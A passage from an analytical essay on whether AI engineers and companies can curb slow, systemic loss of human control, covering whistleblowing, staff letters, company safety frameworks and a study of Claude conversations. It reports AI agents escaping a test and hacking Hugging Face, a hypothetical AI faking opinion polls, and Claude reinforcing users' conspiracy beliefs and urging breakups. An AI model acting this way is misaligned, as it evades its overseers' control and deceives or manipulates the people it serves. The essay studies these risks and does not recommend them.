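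Legislators have begun to fill this gap, but mainly for sudden dangers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, protects certain safety staff who report a catastrophic risk. It defines such a risk by the deaths, injuries or damage a single incident could cause, but a slow loss of control involves no single incident. A federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover current and former employees and contractors who report a breach of federal law on AI, a security weakness, or a company's failure to deal with a specific danger to the public. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) described the bill as still pending on 5 November 2026, about 18 months after Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it. In late September he had tried to speed it through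 the Senate by unanimous consent.

Even under a perfect law, an engineer would have little to report about slow, systemic risks. A bank commits no crime by replacing its loan officers with software that works, and it will probably announce the change to its shareholders. The engineer's most useful disclosure might be data, such as an internal study finding that customers had stopped checking the system's decisions. Researchers need such evidence, but it would only open the debate about adoption.

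Retaliation is also hard to prove, as a dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows. The company fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The researchers alleged that OpenAI had punished them for being outspoken or for working with outside researchers, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI denied this and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, a non-profit that investigated the hack. He wrote in a post, which Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces, that OpenAI had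 given his communication with METR as the reason, and that talking to METR was his job.

Outsiders can't tell who is right. Colleagues who still work there don't know either, but they have to decide what to risk, and Wang warned that they would learn to keep quiet. Earlier cases left similar doubts. Google parted with the researcher Timnit Gebru in 2020 while she was trying to publish a paper on the harms of ever larger language models. *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (2024) calls this a firing, but Google said it had accepted her resignation.

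People who have left can speak more freely. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after the Hugging Face hack with a dire warning about where the technology was heading, and KJZZ reports that the warning caught lawmakers' attention. David Robinson left OpenAI's safety systems team and criticised the company's optimism in *The Atlantic*, according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026). Both attracted more attention than most engineers will, but it would take several more steps for that attention to change how people use AI.

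### If rivals replace what a company withholds

A hypothetical example helps estimate one engineer's influence. Suppose a company supplies 20% of the AI that businesses use to replace office staff, then leaves the market. Its customers turn to rivals, who replace 90% of that supply, or 18 of the 20 percentage points. Total use therefore falls by 2%.

Now suppose that one engineer at the company has a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing that decision. In expectation, she cuts total use by 0.002%. Even the full 2% cut might only delay the growth in total use. If total use grows by 20% a year, the delay is about 40 days, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing it amounts to an expected delay of about an hour.

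If all her colleagues joined her and made the withdrawal certain, their combined expected effect would be 1,000 times hers alone, but total use would still fall by only 2%. Few people would call 40 days "substantial" in a process that takes decades, though someone could say so of a 2% fall.

The 90% replacement rate is the weak point in the example because it depends on how many companies withdraw. When one company with 20% of the market leaves, the others have to grow by less than a quarter to replace 90% of its supply. If engineers got companies with 80% of the market to withdraw, the rest would have to grow to more than four and a half times their size. If the remaining companies could only double their supply, total use would fall by 60%. By comparison, four companies that each cut total use by 2% would cut it by 8% altogether. So engineers might achieve far more by acting across companies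 than by acting separately, at least until new suppliers appeared.

### Trying, helping and being able

An hour could still be worth a great deal. If the 10% chance of a permanent loss of control in the earlier illustration falls in proportion to AI use, cutting use by 0.002% is worth as much as securing the future of 16,000 people. This assumption is generous, since a short delay might not lower the chance at all, but someone who accepts it has a strong reason to try.

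A small chance of success can justify trying, but it doesn't make an engineer able to succeed. A lottery ticket can be worth buying if the prize is large enough, yet nobody would say that the buyer is able to win. Of 1,000 engineers in this position, 999 would change nothing, and the other would delay the process by 40 days. An equally small chance of doing harm could outweigh that benefit. If the engineer's campaign is just as likely to make managers sideline everyone who shares her worries, she may have no reason to start it.

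Philosophers have argued for decades about contributions that seem too small to matter. Shelly Kagan's *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) defends judging them by their expected value. Buying one chicken almost never changes how many chickens farmers raise. But suppose a butcher orders 25 more each time he has sold 25. Each shopper then has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 chickens, so each purchase adds one chicken to his orders on average. Kagan thought the harms people cause together have triggers of this kind, even when nobody can see them. The same reasoning would apply to resignations if management would drop a product after the fiftieth, because each engineer who resigned might be the one who triggered that decision.

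Julia Nefsky replied in the same year that there may be no trigger. The public's influence over its government is a plausible example, since it might fade over many years without any one firm's decision to automate making the loss worse. Mark Budolfson has added that real supply chains have slack, so the expected effect of one purchase can be far smaller than the average effect. A company also has slack if it expects some of its engineers to leave each month and hires ahead.

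Nefsky later argued in *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017) that an act can help to bring about an outcome that would have happened anyway, as long as the outcome might still have failed to happen because too few people acted. For example, a signature can help a letter succeed even if the letter would have succeeded without it. This account suits engineers well, but it also shows how much they depend on other people, since a person can help to prevent something without being able to prevent it alone.

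None of this excuses an engineer who does nothing. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the results. He did not conclude that nobody is responsible, nor did he accept that people are generally excused because somebody else would have done the same thing. By that reasoning, an engineer can be responsible for building a system even if a rival would have built it.

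Thompson was mostly concerned with decisions that somebody could call wrong. Iris Marion Young's *Responsibility for Justice* (2011) deals with injustice that arises when many people follow accepted rules and pursue ordinary aims, which is closer to the slow route. In her best-known example, shoppers and retailers keep the sweatshop system going, although few of them intend any harm. Young held that everyone who contributes to such a system shares a responsibility to change it, though they are not to blame in the way a culprit is, and that they can meet this responsibility only by acting with others. How much they should do depends on their power, privileges, interest in change and ability to organise.

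Engineers at leading AI companies do well on most of those measures. They are rich, their employers need them, and they already know each other. Young's account therefore implies that they should do more than most people, but it can't establish whether organising would work.

### Can a group do what no member can?

A group can do things its members can't do alone, as when ten people lift a piano. This is less obvious when the people haven't organised. Virginia Held considered this in a 1970 paper about strangers in a subway carriage who watch one passenger strangle another. Several passengers together could easily stop the attacker, but none could do so safely alone. Held thought they could share responsibility for standing by, because anyone could see what was needed. If the right action were unclear, they might still be responsible for failing to organise themselves well enough to choose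 one.

It is unclear whether engineers can prevent a slow loss of control. If every engineer at every leading AI company stopped work tomorrow, frontier development would slow greatly, and no new models would appear for a while. But businesses could keep adopting existing models, which might be good enough to replace a lot of people. A strike that also shut down existing systems would do more, but it would have to last until societies had found a better arrangement, and the engineers would have to agree on what that was.

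Engineers acting together can overturn a decision at the top of an AI company, as OpenAI's staff showed in November 2023. Within days of the board dismissing the chief executive, Sam Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to move to Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Altman returned and most of the directors left. But the staff had unusual advantages. Microsoft had offered them jobs, major investors also wanted Altman back, and many employees owned shares that were about to lose value. Their demand that the company carry on as before was also easier to meet than a demand to give up sales.

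Protests by Google's staff in 2018 changed what the company did for several years, but they did not end the military work they opposed. About 4,000 employees signed a letter against Google's part in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. The Pentagon continued the programme with other contractors, including Palantir, and Google dropped its weapons pledge in 2025.

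Employees have since tried to deal with replacement by organising across companies. In 2026, hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI signed a letter on military AI after Anthropic rejected an arrangement with the US Department of War that the other two companies were reportedly negotiating to accept. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*, the signers believed that officials were using each company's fear that the other would give in. They argued that this could work only while staff didn't know where their counterparts stood, so the letter was meant to tell them. It's a sensible response to the problem in the invented example, although agreement among employees at two companies is still far from a joint refusal by the companies themselves.

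Amazon employees have objected to the adoption of AI itself. In the *AI Open Letter* from Amazon Employees for Climate Justice (AECJ), they complain that Amazon forces them to use AI while investing in a future in which it can discard them more easily. This complaint is much closer to slow, systemic risk than a letter about weapons is. If Amazon agreed to all the letter's demands, one very large employer would change how it uses AI, but its competitors would be free to carry on.

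### *Pacing the Frontier*

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the letter with the most powerful signers, appeared in July 2026. In it, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. One early copy carried 1,171 names, and Willison (2026) put the number at 1,324 a few days later. The signers said that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. That is close to saying that premises (3) and (4) hold in their own workplaces, though the signers had a faster danger in mind.

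Many of the letter's signatories were not engineers in the sense used here. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the letter, while Meta declined to comment. The letter is therefore poor evidence that staff can force their managers to change course, but better evidence that people at all levels of these companies think they need outside help.

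The signers asked for tools to slow automated research, but did not ask anyone to use them yet. That helped people with different views to sign. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes Danny Sawyer of Google, who thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good but would rather have a plan than panic. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take. The commentator Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thought the letter went about as far as it could without losing signatures.

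Slowing AI research would do little about ordinary adoption. An insurer could keep replacing its claims staff with existing models while every leading company paused. One signer, Edward Hughes, chief scientist at a company called Inherent, raised something like slow, systemic risk. He commented that society will benefit only if people understand how large numbers of people use advanced AI together, and that pacing would give them time to learn. That time would help, but somebody would still have to use it to change how people adopt AI.

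Five months later, the clearest results are promises and proposals. Altman said in September that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access. By early December, OpenAI had allowed at least some form of evaluators inside the company, according to Zvi's *AI #197*. OpenAI had also suggested tracking progress by how well its models predict text before further training. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in November, California unveiled proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors at AI companies, and Representative Lori Trahan added self-improving AI to the catastrophic risks in her FRONTIER Act. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) found it unclear on 1 December what form Congress's work on AI would take.

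It is hard to know how much of this to credit to the letter. OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face earlier that month, and Altman said the incident had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Politicians might have acted after that without hearing from any engineers. But the letter may have helped, because a request is easier to grant when the people who would have to comply with it have signed it.

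### When AI writes the code

What engineers have won by threatening to leave depends on their employers needing them. *Global Software Engineering in the Age of GitHub and Zoom* (2021) says that technology workers have power because they are scarce and valuable. That may be changing fastest at the AI companies. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's own software in May.

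Kulveit and colleagues' argument about strikes in general may therefore apply to engineers first, so an engineer who plans to use her leverage later might find that she has waited too long.

The 80% figure probably overstates the change so far, because it comes from the company and measures code rather than work. If total code had grown fivefold, people would still be writing as much as before while producing only a fifth of the total. In *AI #190*, Zvi described the volume at Anthropic in October as still growing exponentially. Somebody also has to decide what to build, judge whether the result is safe and take the blame if it isn't. If a company came to depend on a few hundred people for that, each would be harder to replace, and a few hundred people can organise more easily than several thousand.

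Which effect is larger will depend on whether AI systems also learn to make those judgements. Until then, staff probably have less power to stop a company from writing software than they had in 2023. They may have just as much power to embarrass it, because the public would still notice if most of its safety researchers resigned on the same day.

### Whether to work there at all

Some people who worry about AI think that safety researchers should not work at these companies. In a forum post, *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*, Remmelt Ellen argued that safety researchers can't keep up with colleagues who are making models larger and more complicated. He also argued that the researchers' methods make AI easier to sell, and that their findings about dangerous abilities may inspire others to build those abilities. In his view, managers can move them to commercial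 work when competition increases, and their presence helps the company recruit idealistic staff and reassure politicians and customers.

80,000 Hours, a career advice charity that advertises such jobs, disagreed. A staff member replied that working at a leading AI company could be the best step for some people, even in roles outside safety. Another reader argued that if a worried researcher turns the job down, somebody less worried will take it, and the company will be a little more careless. That reader also thought colleagues might take a worried engineer more seriously than a safety researcher, whose job is to raise concerns.

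Ellen answered that this treats the decision as an individual one. If a whole community of researchers and career advisers stopped endorsing the companies, the public would notice, just as it notices a protest but not a single protester. The disagreement resembles the difference between separate and joint withdrawal in the invented example. The case for taking the job is strong if nobody else will refuse it and weaker if many others will, but someone has to organise those refusals.

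Much of the exchange was about whether insiders would ever speak out. Ellen knew of no researcher at a leading company who had decided to blow the whistle. His critic replied that there was nothing to report yet, because current models were not dangerous enough. Since then, Kokotajlo and others have spoken publicly, and people inside OpenAI worked with METR, which published a detailed account of the Hugging Face hack. Outsiders would have learned less if no safety researchers had worked at OpenAI. Ellen could reply that OpenAI then fired its main technical contact with METR, whatever the reason, and that the company still sells its models.

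Departures haven't obviously slowed the industry either, and people who leave one AI company for another take their skills to a competitor. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* lists several senior people who left OpenAI or its safety teams in 2024 and 2025. John Schulman, a co-founder who had led alignment work, went to Anthropic and then to Thinking Machines, another AI company. Lilian Weng, a former head of safety, also went to Thinking Machines.

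Ellen's point about sales deserves more weight than it got, particularly for the slow route. A safety researcher who makes a model more reliable lowers the chance of an accident, but also removes one of the customer's reasons for keeping a person in the job. She may well be right to do it, since unreliable systems also cause harm. But an engineer who mainly worries that people will hand over too much to AI could instead work for a hospital, a bank or a ministry that is deciding how much to hand over. She would have a say in how AI is adopted there, although only at one employer among millions.

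## What company safety work covers and what it leaves out

Unlike its engineers, a company can decide how to train its models, what they may help with and when to release them, and one decision can affect millions of people within a day. According to premise (4a), these decisions still don't protect anyone from slow, systemic risks, because safety work changes models while the risks come from how people use them.

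Much of the safety work at AI companies consists of steps to stop a particular model from causing harm. For example, if testers find that a new model could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, the company can train the model to refuse such requests and add a second system that monitors conversations and blocks attempts to get around the training. It can also restrict the model to laboratories it has vetted, and guard the model's files so that nobody steals a copy and removes the protections. If these measures seem too weak, it can delay the release.

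If testers found that the model did payroll as well as an experienced clerk, the company would advertise the result, and nobody would treat it as a warning. The safety staff would only have to make sure that the model didn't make up salary figures.

Engineers in older industries assess a system's safety in the setting where people will use it. For a self-driving car, that means particular roads, speed limits and weather. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls this "downstream" safety. It calls most safety work on the leading AI models "upstream" because that work deals with questions that don't depend on the customer, such as whether a model could evade human control or explain how to make a bomb.

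### What the companies test for

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework, a policy that ties safeguards to the dangerous capabilities their models reach. They revise these frameworks often. Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026 and weakened a promise to pause development. The 2025 versions are easy to compare because each lists the capabilities that require extra safeguards.

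| Framework | Capabilities that call for extra safeguards |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (May 2025) | Helping to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automating AI research |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Helping to make biological or chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | Helping to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; speeding up AI research; undermining human control |

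Everything in the table is something a single model might be able to do, so a company can test for it. OpenAI's framework covers a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. A permanent loss of control would easily meet the last condition, but testers couldn't measure it by examining a model. A company that ties its safeguards to test results will tend to leave such a risk out, even if its staff worry about it.

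European rules come closer to covering slow, systemic risks. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act, and all three companies signed it. Signatories must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and people losing the ability to direct or shut down a model. They must also look for other systemic risks, and the code's suggestions include risks to democratic processes and economic security, and risks from the concentration of power.

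But each company judges whether any of these is a systemic risk as the Act defines it, and it can reasonably conclude that ordinary firms' use of an average model is not. So the code allows a company to examine part of the slow route but doesn't clearly require it to.

### Why Google DeepMind set structural risks aside

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company hopes to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a system at least as good as the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. The company divides the risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and explains in some detail why it devotes the paper to the first two.

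They leave out mistakes because they expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and staged release, to make severe harm from mistakes unlikely. They leave out structural risks because these are much harder for a developer to address. Such risks often call for new norms or institutions, and people may need a broad political discussion to decide what would count as a solution.

Their examples of structural risks include AI systems taking over more and more political and economic responsibilities, so that humanity gradually loses control, for which they cite Kulveit and colleagues and Critch. These researchers, who work at a leading company, called this gradual loss of control serious but placed it outside their technical plan. One of them, Allan Dafoe, had helped introduce the structural perspective six years earlier.

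This supports premise (4a), since these researchers know what their tools can do. But a company also has an interest in finding that a hard problem belongs to somebody else, and the paper's conclusion follows partly from its definition. Shah and colleagues define structural risks as harms that nobody could have prevented just by changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls, so aligning one system can't prevent a structural risk. The definition doesn't settle whether the slow loss of control is such a risk, and they classify it as one without arguing the point.

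Some of their other examples don't fully fit the definition. One is that humanity's values could become fixed if everyone relied on the same AI assistant for morally important decisions. The company that made the assistant could surely do something about that, for instance by training it to set out the considerations on each side before, or instead of, giving a verdict. Shah and colleagues also point out that alignment research can help governments, because a regulator can require models to meet a loosely worded standard only if developers know how to train a model to meet it.

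Dafoe and other researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI have since examined more closely what safety work on models leaves out. In *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), they mainly worry that tests before release will miss abilities that customers add later by giving a model more computing power, better tools or secret data. They also discuss "diffusion effects", the combined effects of many AI systems in wide use. Examples include a flaw shared by everyone who relies on a dominant model, and AI agents in financial markets setting off failures in one another.

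Nobody can predict such effects by examining a model on its own, so Goemans and colleagues want additional rules for whole companies, AI agents and the cloud services that run those agents. Both of their examples could happen quickly, but the same reasoning applies to slow effects, which also depend on how many people use a model and what they use it for.

In *ASTRA*, a proposed safety framework for India, Aggarwal, Basotia and colleagues (2026) classify a risk as a safety risk if releasing a new version of the AI could conceivably reduce it. They exclude labour-market disruption, "cognitive atrophy" and digital addiction because, they argue, technical work alone can't solve them, although they count such risks among the most existential that AI poses.

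Their test is useful because it gives different results for different parts of the slow route. A new version of an accounting model would not restore the clerks' wages unless it worked so badly that firms stopped using it. But a new version of a chatbot could well be less addictive, so Aggarwal and colleagues seem to have given up on reducing addiction too early.

### Can aligned systems add up to a bad outcome?

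An operator's instructions concern her own business, so humanity could lose control even if every AI system does what its operator wants and almost no operator wants humanity to lose control.

The invented country, whose government gets 60 of its 100 units of revenue from taxes on wages, shows how this could happen. Suppose it has 1,000 employers of equal size, so each one's staff contribute 0.06 units. An employer asks an honest AI adviser whether replacing her staff would weaken citizens' hold on the government. The adviser truthfully replies that it would cut the government's revenue by 0.06%, which sounds harmless. The other 999 employers get the same answer and also replace their staff, and the wage taxes disappear without any AI system having deceived or disobeyed anyone.

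A better adviser might add that the combined effect would matter if everyone did this. The employer may well agree, but she can't decide for the others, and the warning gives her no reason to think they will hold back.

Companies could design AI systems to serve humanity as a whole and refuse work that adds to systemic risks. An accounting system would then refuse, for the good of society, to do a customer's accounts. The company would lose the customer, and the system would be overruling her. Shah and colleagues describe a misaligned AI system that plans a city most people wouldn't like. It believes they would agree if they knew better, so it fakes opinion polls to get the plan adopted. Openly refusing work is much less sinister than faking a poll, but a society that let AI systems decide what work to allow would also have given up a good deal of control.

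Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier criticised the idea that a model can be safe or unsafe in itself. In *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay for their newsletter AI Snake Oil, they compared making a model that nobody can misuse to making a computer that nobody can misuse. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether the user is a marketer or a fraudster, because the user decides what to reveal.

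*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to the essay, argues that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the product or the place of use, and that blanket claims either way don't help. That seems right for viruses, where the request often reveals the danger. But slow, systemic risks are harder to handle than the fraudulent email. Even a model with complete information about its customer would not have enough to judge the risk, because the outcome depends on what all the other customers do.

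In *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge* (2025), AI researcher Stephen Casper argues that alignment would be enough only if no catastrophe could come from systemic effects and the people in control of AI were reliably benevolent and responsible. He considers both conditions highly uncertain. He compares AI to nuclear technology, which does what its users want. Reactors reliably produce electricity and bombs reliably destroy cities, but the world remains in danger of nuclear war.

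The comparison works well for the condition about people, since somebody has to order a nuclear attack. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) adds that many current alignment techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely, but that other approaches to alignment could avoid this. A slow loss of control needs no malicious owner, however, so the condition about systemic effects matters more to premise (4a). Casper mainly cites other work on those effects, including that of Kulveit and colleagues. His essay therefore explains why alignment might not be enough, but it adds no evidence that systemic effects would be catastrophic.

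### What Anthropic asks of Claude

Companies influence how people use AI because they design the models people use. If Anthropic changes how Claude answers a certain kind of question, the change affects everyone who asks, including officials and journalists.

Anthropic has tried to use this influence deliberately. In January 2026 it published a new constitution for Claude (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles*). The constitution describes at length the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants the model to have. Anthropic uses it in training, but admits in its announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, that Claude's answers might not always live up to the constitution.

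Anthropic's constitution for Claude directly addresses concentrated power. Like Kulveit and colleagues, Anthropic observes that people who wanted to seize power have usually needed helpers who could refuse. It wants Claude to refuse too, even if the request comes from Anthropic. If an automated police force ran on Claude and the training remained effective, it might disobey orders to help someone seize power.

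However, Claude is supposed to refuse only when the concentration of power is illegitimate. Anthropic suggests judging this by whether someone gains power through a fair process, remains accountable and acts openly. A ministry that replaces its clerks after a public debate and a vote in parliament would meet these criteria. So the constitution offers some protection against a dictator who uses surveillance cameras, but little against a loss of control that happens lawfully. The constitution also applies to Anthropic's general-access models and may not fully fit its specialised models.

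Anthropic also wants Claude to support people's independent judgement. Claude may let people rely on it in ways they would endorse on reflection. If someone asks for code and doesn't want to learn programming, Claude can write it. If she has said she wants to improve, Claude should help her learn. This could protect many people from habits they would regret, but it would hardly affect an employer who replaces her staff with AI, because on reflection she may still endorse the decision.

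The Oversight Board's *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight* criticizes the constitution for giving users no rights or safeguards and no procedure for settling conflicts among its aims. The Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* describes it as a tool for alignment that neither binds the company nor makes it legally liable. A later chief executive could therefore remove the parts about power. The constitution may reduce the risk among people who use Claude, but we can't tell from the text by how much.

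### What 1.5 million conversations showed

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how far Claude supports people's judgement in practice. The study analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic, and the other two had helped to write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

They consider a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that she has false beliefs about it, makes value judgements that aren't really her own, or acts against her values. Because a transcript rarely shows a person's values, they mostly measured disempowerment *potential*, or whether a conversation could lead to one of these results.

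To protect users' privacy, AI models read the conversations. A small model filtered out irrelevant ones, such as purely technical conversations, and a larger model rated the rest on a scale from none to severe. When the researchers compared its ratings with people's, over 95% were within one level. The filter missed just over 10% of the conversations it should have kept.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort someone's beliefs about reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. In some of these, Claude assured users that their relatives or the intelligence services were conspiring against them. In other conversations, it called users' partners toxic or told users to leave them. It also wrote complete romantic messages for users to send and told them how many hours to wait before sending them.

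In some conversations, harm had visibly occurred. Users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, and in 0.018% they had acted in a way that conflicted with their values. Some regretted sending a message Claude had drafted because it didn't sound like them. The true figures are probably higher, since people who regret taking a chatbot's advice don't always return to the conversation to say so.

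If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, even a rate of 0.076% would mean 76,000 severe cases daily. The danger varied by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of harm, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, and found that moderate and severe potential became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025. They could not tell why. Anthropic had released new models shortly before the rise, but users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different users may have started leaving ratings.

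Users also gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more often than to conversations in general. A company that trained its models simply to please people might therefore unintentionally make them more disempowering.

To see whether ordinary training has this effect, the researchers tested a preference model, which scores answers during training by how much people are likely to prefer them. They wrote 360 prompts meant to invite disempowering answers, had Claude produce 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to select among them. The selected answers were about as disempowering as answers picked at random. Training the preference model to favor helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness had neither fixed the problem nor made it much worse.

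For premise (4a), this result matters more than the rates because it points to something Anthropic could change. Sharma and colleagues recommend preference models that explicitly reward leaving people in charge. If a new version of the imaginary chatbot halved the severe cases, there would be 38,000 fewer every day. An engineer who advised one hospital on adopting AI could not reach that many people. However, the study only measures the problem, and only among one company's users. A chatbot that flattered less might also lose some users to one that flattered more.

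The study also measures something narrower than the slow route. The researchers looked at single conversations, so they couldn't follow someone who relied on Claude a little more each month. Their definition counts lost skills only if people need them to understand the world or act on their values, and it ignores whether people have fewer choices than before. It could therefore miss a clerk who loses her job to Claude but understands her situation and knows what she thinks of it.

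Sharma and colleagues suggest one way the two could connect. Before people have to compete with AI systems working alone, they will probably compete with people who use AI. If those people let the AI's values replace their own, and still win because they work faster, then more and more of the important work will reflect values that nobody chose. The study doesn't test this idea. About 40% of the conversations concerned software development, where AI already does a lot of paid work, and the potential for disempowerment there was very low. So a worker can hand over a lot of work to AI without showing any of the signs the researchers looked for.

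### What the companies know about work

Some of the companies' economic research is more relevant to slow, systemic risks. Since February 2025, Anthropic's Economic Index has sorted conversations with Claude by the kind of work involved and by whether the user works with Claude or hands the task over to it. In the index's September 2025 report, businesses that connected Claude to their own software handed tasks over in 77% of cases, compared with about half for people using the chatbot.

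That is a measure of delegation, which Kulveit and colleagues' theory needs. But it can't show whether anyone lost a job or whether the firm could take the task back. It also covers only Anthropic's customers. If a firm moved all its automated work from Claude to a rival's model, the index would record less automation even though the firm was automating just as much.

OpenAI's GDPval, also from September 2025, has professionals compare work by AI models with work by people on tasks from 44 occupations. It tests ability, so a high score suggests what firms might automate but not what they have automated. Neither project lowers the risk by itself. Governments could use the results to prepare, but employers could also use them to decide whom to replace.

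Premise (4a) is therefore too strong if it means that safety work can't affect how people use AI. A company can probably do a lot about chatbots that flatter people or think for them, at least among its own users. Unless it refuses to sell to its customers, it has much less influence over how many people they employ, or over whether governments still need their citizens once those jobs have gone.

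### Would aligned AI solve the rest?

Casper concluded that people worried about AI should put more effort into government capacity, transparency, accountability and disaster preparedness. Commenters on the essay argued at length about what alignment is for.

Steven Byrnes, who works on technical alignment, said that neither he nor his colleagues think it is sufficient. Nearly every alignment researcher he could think of also talked about governance and races between companies. But he insisted that alignment is necessary because, without it, more and more people would be able to build powerful systems that didn't care whether humans lived or died, and doing so would be very profitable until it ended in disaster.

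Byrnes compared alignment to the equipment that laboratories use to contain dangerous viruses. He argued that inventing better equipment isn't a waste of time just because some laboratories study such viruses without adequate precautions. Somebody has to develop the equipment while others persuade laboratories to use it. He thought Casper had wrongly set these two kinds of work against each other.

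Casper replied that he was judging people by what they do, and that a large part of the AI safety community acts as if alignment were enough. He also doubted that further progress on alignment was necessary, since he thought existing methods were more likely than not good enough. He thought a catastrophe would probably come from people who ignored the best safety practices of their time. He was glad that solutions to alignment exist, but thought the leading companies gave them more attention than their usefulness justified. Progress on alignment could also speed up AI development and make misuse more dangerous.

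Byrnes acknowledged that he has to assume future systems will be much harder to align than present ones. Casper has to assume that methods that work tolerably well today will keep working on far more capable systems. If Byrnes is right, a company's alignment work prevents a different catastrophe, and somebody still has to deal with the slow one. Neither claims that alignment alone would stop the slow catastrophe.

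Another commenter came close to claiming that, arguing that once people have powerful AI that they can control or align, most coordination problems become solvable because people can solve them by being smarter. The commenter thought it would be odd to expect today's institutional difficulties to persist after the arrival of systems far more competent than any human. On this view, the struggle lasts a few decades at most, rather than being "neverending", and then humanity hands over to a successor, such as AI systems or people with enhanced intelligence.

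Casper suspected that this view depends on normal institutions losing control to a small regime, which he thought unlikely. He also warned that people could use the view to justify harmful actions. The commenter replied that the view didn't depend on such a regime. The commenter argued that institutions had already changed to cope with the internet and democracy and would change again, and that what mattered was whether they made good decisions.

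Better AI might help states check whether others are keeping to an agreement, or find agreements that human negotiators had missed. But the commenter has to assume that coordination fails mainly because people aren't clever enough. The board members in Critch's story understand the problem, but none wants to be the first to slow down. A cleverer adviser helps only if it can offer them an agreement they would trust. If some of them gain from the present arrangement, they may use equally clever advisers to block such an agreement.

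The commenter must also assume that help arrives while people still have enough influence to use it. The handover the commenter expects would leave present-day humans with little further say over the outcome. Many would call that a success if people chose it freely and their successors governed well, but it would be hard to distinguish from the loss of control in premise (1) if people drifted into it one reasonable decision at a time.

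## How competition limits a company acting alone

A company that can't remove a risk by redesigning its models can still refuse to sell them for certain purposes. For example, it might refuse to supply systems that decide welfare claims unless an official checks each decision. Premise (4b) of the argument is that such a refusal achieves little, because rivals supply what the company withholds. Competition also discourages the company from refusing, since it bears the whole cost and shares the benefit with everyone else.

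### A game with five companies

Suppose five companies supply all the AI systems a government uses, and each could ban its own models from making unchecked welfare decisions. A ban costs the company that adopts it 10 units in lost sales. Each ban is worth 3 units to each of the five, because they would rather do business in a country whose officials still understand what the government is doing.

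| Other companies with a ban | Result for a company that adopts one | Result for a company that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −7 | 0 |
| 1 | −4 | 3 |
| 2 | −1 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 9 |
| 4 | 5 | 12 |

A company that adopts the ban alone gives up 10 and gets back 3, a net loss of 7. If all five adopt it, each gives up 10 and gets back 15, a net gain of 5. But a company does better by 7 without its own ban, however many others adopt one. If all five act on that, none adopts a ban and each gets 0 instead of 5. Economists call this a public-goods game.

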